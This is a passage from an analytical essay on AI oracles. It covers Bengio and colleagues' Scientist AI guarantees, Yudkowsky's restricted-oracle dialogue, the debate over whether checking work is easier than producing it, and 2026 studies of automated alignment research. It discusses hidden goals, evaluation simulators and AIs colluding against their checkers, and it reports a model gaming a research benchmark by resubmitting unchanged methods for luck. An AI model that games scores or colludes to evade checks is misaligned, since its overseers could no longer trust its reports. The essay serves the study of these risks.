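Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour the true meaning because facts explain more. If a compound is toxic, that one fact accounts for reports from many laboratories in many languages. The argument is plausible for toxic compounds, which leave plenty of evidence, but weaker for a hidden goal, which may not have left any yet.

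In a talk about the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also named this as a possible weak point. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said he could not completely rule out a drift in the meaning of the latent variables. He suggested checking that the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. This check would reveal a large change in meaning, but it might miss a drift from "true" to "generally accepted", because ordinary language models learned their words from people who also confuse the two.

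### Trusting only the confident answers

Bengio argues that safety does not require a full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he does not claim to have one. He treats the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" if the probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The Predictor might have learned the answer and still output "unknown". But he says people can trust its confident answers, at least as data and computing power increase. If people treat "unknown" as a reason not to go ahead, they lose some opportunities but avoid the harm.

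Bengio and colleagues define overconfidence using a tolerance ρ. The Predictor is overconfident if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 10%, it would be overconfident if it assigned a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability was below 90%. They prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, provided the Predictor's answers to those questions converge to the posterior.

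The proof is only a few lines long and adds little to the assumption of convergence. Every overconfident answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2, and the assumption already implies that such differences become rare. Even if the assumption is correct, an unusual question can still get an overconfident answer, and a question about a new kind of AI system is likely to be unusual.

Many important statements, such as forecasts of harm, are neither certainly true nor certainly false. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. The statement "The posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, and a Predictor with enough computing power could assign it a probability near 0 or 1.

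For the company with the new AI system, a confident "no" would mean that the evidence makes a hidden goal very improbable, but the evidence may not support that conclusion. If the dataset contains few well-documented cases of hidden goals, an honest Predictor might give every new system a 20% chance of having one, and a company that waited for a confident "no" would never release anything. An oracle that answered "unknown" to every question would also meet Bengio's standard of never misleading anyone with a confident answer.

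How useful the Predictor would be therefore depends on how often it gives confident answers and how often these are right. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper has no figures for either. They suggest that testers could reword or translate a question and see whether the probability changes, or compare the answers to "X" and "someone said X".

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

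A Predictor could approximate the posterior closely and still distort a few answers to bring about a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with the rule they also apply to performative questions, which keeps the outcomes of a Predictor's answers out of the current training run. Under this rule, training must never reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause.

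The requirement rules out training a system to give answers that users like. It also rules out some ordinary business practices, such as withdrawing one version of a Predictor because customers disliked its forecasts and keeping another that they preferred, because the company would then be selecting Predictors by their effects.

Bengio explains the reasoning with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and winning takes about a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of making all of them. Go programs win because their training rewarded winning. A Predictor should be just as unlikely to manipulate people successfully over many answers by chance, so its designers try to keep anything that would reward manipulation out of its training.

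The paper also states the requirement formally. If two futures share the same past and the prior treats them as equally likely, then after their labels are swapped, training should treat the relabelled Predictors exactly as it treated the originals. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry, but engineers would have to make training symmetric too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry of training is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour. It also gives no protection when the prior treats the two futures differently.

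The plan for Scientist AI is to start training from a randomly initialised network, so the argument does not carry over to the language models that companies deploy in 2026, which learned first by imitating human text and then from rewards. Restricting such a model to answering questions makes it an oracle, but not a Scientist AI.

### Withholding an answer because of predicted harm

The Scientist AI also has a guardrail, which can withhold an answer even when the Predictor is confident of it. People first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the code around the Predictor asks it how probable H would be if the system released the answer, and how probable if it did not. The comparison uses log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

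ln(p / (1 − p)).

If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, the system gives no prediction.

For example, suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of H at 1 in 1,000 if the system withholds the answer and 2 in 1,000 if it releases it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so the system withholds the answer if α = 0.5 and releases it if α = 1.

This kind of abstention differs from "I don't know". It shows only that the Predictor expected releasing the answer to do harm, not what the answer was or how confident the Predictor was in it.

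A threshold for each answer does not limit the total risk. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.09. If the increases add up, the total is 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90. A risk that started at 1 in 1,000 would end at about 8%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They leave the designers of a particular system to work out how to choose α so that the total stays below that limit.

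The rule also depends on silence being the safe choice. A hospital might ask whether its ventilator software has a dangerous fault, and patients could die if it gets no answer. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis.

The guardrail relies on the Predictor to compare two situations, only one of which will occur. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately evaluating counterfactuals about the system's own answers as an open problem. The guardrail is also circular, because a Predictor that gives harmful answers may underestimate their harm and approve them.

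### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The central theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper concerns Predictors that get past their own guardrail. They call a Predictor dangerous if its released answers, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with giving no answers at all. The honest posterior supplies the probabilities for this judgement. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

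probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of loss, which measures a Predictor's overall distance from the posterior.

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network is random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction, in any band and at any stage.

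The following numbers are invented. Say there are two bands. Before training, one in ten billion Predictors in the low-loss band is dangerous, and one in a billion in the high-loss band, so R_shell is one in a billion. If training never multiplies either fraction by more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Suppose training ends in the low-loss band 90% of the time. The probability is then at most

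0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in five million, which is within the bound. If C_bad were a billion instead, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing.

The general proof takes the same weighted average over all the bands. It is correct and very short, but it does not show whether the two factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

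0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They present this as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the number can change enormously. A neural network's errors tend to be correlated, because it handles similar questions in similar ways. If a single flaw produced all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be 1%.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. If all directions are equally likely, the average share of the error that falls on m harm-relevant dimensions out of d is m/d. With 10,000 relevant dimensions out of a trillion, the average share is one part in 100 million, and much larger shares are exponentially rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the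 loss.

An evaluation simulator is a plausible example of a single flaw that causes many errors. If the Predictor has learned to estimate what a human reviewer would consider harmful, rather than what is actually harmful, it will approve every reply whose danger is too subtle for reviewers to notice. Its errors would all be in the same direction without anyone or anything having planned them.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common by accident, if training favours some feature that is correlated with being dangerous. The table lists what the paper does and does not prove.

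| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| The posterior treats futures alike if the prior does | Proved |
| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| Plain statements keep their intended meaning | Argued |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| A perfect copy of the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

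If the assumption in the last row were false, successful training would produce a dangerous Predictor. The Predictors closest to the posterior would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be close to 1.

To test whether R_shell is small, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. If researchers found a lot of them, R_shell would not be small. Finding none would be only weak evidence that it is small, because a few hundred harmless Predictors are too few to establish that the dangerous fraction is as low as one in a billion. Researchers would also have to be able to recognise a dangerous Predictor, which may be as hard as detecting a hidden goal.

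The argument covers only harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The company with the new AI system may be about to release it because of a single "no", so one wrong answer could be enough to cause harm. With the 1% figure from the chatbot example, R_shell is about 1% for a harm that takes one error, and the bound is useless if training makes that error 100 times more common. Breaking the question into many parts would help only if the Predictor had to be wrong about most of them to mislead the company.

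### Does the impossibility theorem cover the Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI as well as to agents. Bengio and colleagues concede that their Scientist AI design only partly answers the ELK challenge. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

The theorem applies to training methods that are indifferent between an honest oracle and an evaluation simulator. The Scientist AI's training objective is supposed to have a single best solution, the posterior, for latent questions as well as checkable ones, so an evaluation simulator would score worse wherever it departed from the posterior. If engineers can build such an objective, training that comes close enough to the optimum will not be indifferent, and the theorem will not apply.

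So far, Bengio and colleagues have stated the property only as a requirement on the design. They likewise state what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. On a latent question, no true answer is available to compare with the Predictor's, so the objective can only penalise answers that fit badly with the data or with each other. A simulator of a confused evaluator would soon contradict itself, but the answers of one that imitated a careful and consistent evaluator might be much harder to tell from the truth.

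Bengio and colleagues also argue that their safety guarantee does not depend on solving ELK in full. If the Predictor reaches an answer through the Explainer, its assumptions must appear in ordinary language, where people can audit them. A hidden process that steered events would either show up in these explanations or produce a long series of coordinated errors, which the bound is meant to make improbable. This is a reasonable answer to fears of a scheming oracle, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether one particular answer is honest.

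### Risks outside the guarantee

Even if both factors in the bound are tiny, several ways to go wrong remain. Bengio and colleagues list most of them.

- *Honest mistakes.* The Predictor may be wrong because it lacks data or computing power. If no record describes a certain kind of hidden goal, even a perfect posterior may miss it.

- *Misuse.* Somebody can ask an honest Predictor how to do harm, or use it as one component of a dangerous agent.

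- *A poor prior or poor data.* The guarantee compares the Predictor with the posterior and not with the world. If somebody has chosen the prior or the records to favour a false conclusion, an accurate Predictor will reach it.

- *Knowledge that the system cannot put into words.* Parts of the network may represent something that never appears in its explanations. The Predictor could then detect signs of a hidden goal without reporting them.

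- *The wrong definition of harm.* The guardrail looks only for the event H that people have specified. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult question and do not try to settle it.

To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask only plain factual questions, and none about how agents behave. For example, a user could not ask what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. Taken literally, the ban on questions about agents would also stop the public from asking whether an AI system has a hidden goal.

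## Whether the questions that remain are worth asking

Banning questions about agents makes the Scientist AI less useful for safety. Yudkowsky argues more generally, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, that once people have restricted an oracle enough to trust it, they often have no obvious use for it.

The argument is a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding problems with it. Alice answers most of his objections with a tighter restriction. The second half is in note form, so some objections are only a line long.

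| What Alice proposes | What Bob objects |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Its builders may fail to give it that goal |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | It may think of a way out that they did not |
| It runs inside several layers of simulation | It can still manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may work out a good deal by itself |
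| It gives answers of a few bits, at fixed times | Few interesting questions have such short answers |
| It says which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | Its choice could help a hostile AI in the future |
| It proves theorems that people chose in advance | This might work, but it is useless |

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is ZFC without the axiom of choice. In Alice's last design, the oracle sends its proof to a proof checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid in ZF and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody reads the proof. If the checker works, the oracle can mislead people only by withholding a proof. That leaves it very little influence, and Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work".

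### Three claims behind the word "useless"

Bob first claims that such answers would not avert a catastrophe. Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. He thinks this would be one more contribution to a large pool, and that the world instead needs protection from other, hostile AIs.

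Most questioners don't need to meet that standard, so an oracle that is useless for Bob's purpose can still be valuable for somebody else's. A company that makes insulin pumps could ask whether ZF proves that its control program never exceeds the maximum dose. An answer of 1 would be worth a great deal to the company and its patients, provided the formal statement described the program and the pump correctly.

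The second claim is that most of the work is in choosing which theorem to prove. Bob speaks for MIRI, the AI safety institute where Yudkowsky works. He says its researchers have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was provable, and when they have, it lasted no more than about a week. He adds that if they had always had Alice's oracle, their own field would be only a week or a month ahead, though some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead.

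This is one institute's experience in a young subject, where people are still looking for the right definitions. Older fields have many precise conjectures, and OpenAI put about 4,000 questions to the model that wrote its 722 manuscripts. The claim is plausible for AI safety but much less plausible for number theory.

Alice then suggests that the oracle could propose theorems as well as prove them. Her example is a "tiling agent", roughly an AI design that can approve successors built on the same principles. Bob's third claim is that this reopens the channel of influence the restrictions had closed, because the oracle could hide a dangerous flaw in the framework it proposes. Even if the theorem is true and the proof valid, the design might still do harm in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

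This claim doesn't depend on what counts as useful, and it applies to anyone who lets an oracle choose among true answers. How strongly it applies depends on how much choice the oracle has. An oracle that picks one of ten theorems written by mathematicians has far less choice than one that writes its own.

Yudkowsky concludes from the conversation that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should describe in detail how they would use it to save the world, because the details often show that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

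### Whether people could check an answer that saves the world

Yudkowsky made a broader claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He said that no output of such an AI is both checkable by people and enough to save the world safely once checked.

The argument is that people cannot save the world this way today, so a plan that would do it must use something the AI has worked out and they have not. Without that knowledge, they cannot foresee everything the plan will cause in the real world. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field, and so of little help.

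The essay compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study it correctly and still not understand why the air comes out cold. Goldman used air conditioners to make a more hopeful point, that people who could not repair one can tell when it works again. But they find out by switching it on, and that kind of test is no help with a plan whose first failure could be fatal.

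Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it.

Christiano also rejects the search for a single act that saves the world. Aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what their developers intend, could reduce the danger gradually. They could speed up safety research, convincingly demonstrate the risk from unaligned systems, and use up resources that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow. He expects AI to generate ideas and find problems in them well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

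He presents these disagreements mostly without argument, and he is writing about aligned AI in general rather than oracles. His point about checking applies to oracles more easily than his other points do, because it concerns the work, not the system that produced it.

Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program. But if a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, that input is a certificate that the program has a bug, and a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

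### Wentworth's counterexample

Alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he writes that people who believe it often have in mind problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These problems are in NP, where "yes" answers are quick to check by definition. Checking is easier than solving in these cases, but they don't show how many of the problems people care about are similar.

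His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that stops, although no algorithm can check every program.

Readers objected that a client can reject a program that is too obscure and ask for another. One reader compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is plainly acceptable, and a client who receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for more sand instead of measuring the pile more precisely.

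The supplier can also provide evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but as another reader noted, it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever multiplied the primes still has them and can hand them over.

Sending work back is less effective against an opponent, who will look for something that seems obviously fine but isn't. One commenter in the discussion argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed mistake meant a death sentence. The response was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching each fraud.

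A further comment points out that a problem remains even if people confirm and fix every flaw an AI reports until it reports no more. They have improved the product, but they still have no reason to believe the AI when it says that nothing is wrong.

The halting problem refutes the claim that checking is *always* easier, but Christiano didn't claim that much. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that they differ because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, in some sense. When Wentworth adopts that one belief, the rest of his views come out mostly like Christiano's. So they disagree about how much valuable work has results that people can check, which no theorem about programs can settle.

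### Research that people judge badly

Safety research, which Christiano hopes AI will speed up, may be unusually hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people make systematic mistakes.

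Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious damage and see what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty. It is hard to judge how much the results reveal about what the AI would do in that position.

An oracle could also be asked to combine the results of many studies, but studies can share mistakes just as several oracles can. If five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, all five will clear it one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all depend on the same flawed test. A combined assessment that assumes independence can therefore be far too confident, even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

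Work from AI systems could make both tasks harder, even if the AI has no hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file *scheming_test.py* and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested for scheming.

Science often recovers from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. Christiano's experience of research comes from a world where such correction usually works, but correction may come too late if people are wrongly assured that a dangerous AI is safe.

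### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some evidence of what AI systems can do on each kind of task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems that already had tests. Two of the three human researchers worked with Anthropic, and the automated researchers ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The problems were ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong.

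For each behaviour, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. They could read each other's results but never saw the test questions.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

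(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 70% would have closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers did not know about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were partial. In one set of comparisons on agreeing with mistaken users, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

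Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from some luck.

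In another comparison, automated researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. This is some evidence against Bob's claim that choosing what to try is most of the work. But people had already chosen the ten behaviours and the tests, which is closer to choosing the theorem.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, Claude Opus 4.8 resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of the same model, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that the model would overlook.

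The tests also measure only a substitute for what people want to know. A model that behaves well because it recognises an audit would score as well as one that had really improved. The study is good evidence that AI can improve scores on tests of bad behaviour, but much weaker evidence about hidden goals.

### Two research questions without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that no program could mark. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle.

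For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave one of the new papers 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

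The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its last reports identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. When one outside reviewing tool rated early drafts more favorably, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

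This gives Christiano only weak support. The reviewers recognised bad work that the agents could not fix, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. The human graders had also spent months on the same questions, which few questioners will have done. Rejecting two poor papers also does not show that the graders would notice a subtle error in a persuasive one.

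The study is therefore stronger evidence about what the agents could produce than about what people can check. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the second task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found most of the same problems. They plan to test newer models.

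### Agents are not oracles

Both studies used agents, which ran their own experiments. An oracle could only suggest experiments, and people would have to carry them out and report the results. Testing the 150 or so methods behind one of the automated researchers' best scores would take about 75 hours of training runs, plus the work of setting up each one. Scores rose steadily during the runs, so much of the agents' success probably came from testing and revising. An oracle that answered once would have to submit its ideas untested, as the 28 human researchers did.

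People could let the oracle revise its suggestions by telling it how each one turned out. It would then give them dozens of answers on one subject, each a program for them to run, so a limit on any single answer would no longer limit how much it told them in total.

Some of the failures Kirgis and colleagues found in agents, such as forgetting instructions and misusing their time, would matter less for an oracle because people would manage the project. Another, drawing large conclusions from small datasets, would matter just as much in an oracle's advice. Neither study tested a system that could only answer questions, so neither shows how much useful research such a system could support.

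### If other people build unrestricted systems

Even a useful oracle might not help if somebody else builds something more dangerous. The first commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's request for safe questions objected in 2012 that one AI that doesn't destroy the world "doesn't automatically save the world". In an example from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, one company refuses to run a dangerous system, and a competitor destroys the world two years later.

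How much this matters depends on the risk from others. Let c be the chance that a group's own system causes a catastrophe, r the chance that somebody else's would, and h the fraction of those other catastrophes that the group's system prevents. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

(1 − c) × (1 − r(1 − h)).

In this invented example, an unrestricted system has c = 30% and h = 60%, while an oracle has c = 1% and h = 10%.

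| Chance of catastrophe from others | Build nothing | Build an oracle | Build an unrestricted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 56% |

With these figures, the oracle is the best choice if the outside risk is 20%, but the unrestricted system is slightly better if that risk is 50%. Bob similarly says that an oracle only 0.01% safer than a more powerful AI would not be worth building.

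One reply is that a trusted oracle could help check the other systems. It might find a security flaw in a competitor's software or a mistake in the argument that a new model is safe. The designers of the Scientist AI hope to use their system in a similar way, to screen the actions of agents. If this help raised h from 10% to 20%, the oracle's figure in the second row would rise to 59%, above the unrestricted system's. It would also fit Christiano's view that AI can reduce the danger by making the risk clear to people who doubt it.

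The reply works best when the oracle finds something wrong, because it can then give evidence that a competitor or regulator can confirm without trusting the oracle. If it finds nothing wrong, they have to trust its answer.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* adds that two sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate against the people who set one to check the other. An AI that designed a machine could promise the AI checking it a share of the gains in return for approval. In the essay's version of this bargain, the checker must verify the promise by reasoning about the other system's code, which the essay says human-level intelligences can't do. A less capable oracle might be less able to make such bargains, but it would also miss more faults.

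The oracle's owners would need access to the other system too, and a competitor may have no reason to grant it. If they find a fault, someone with authority over the competitor still has to act on the report.
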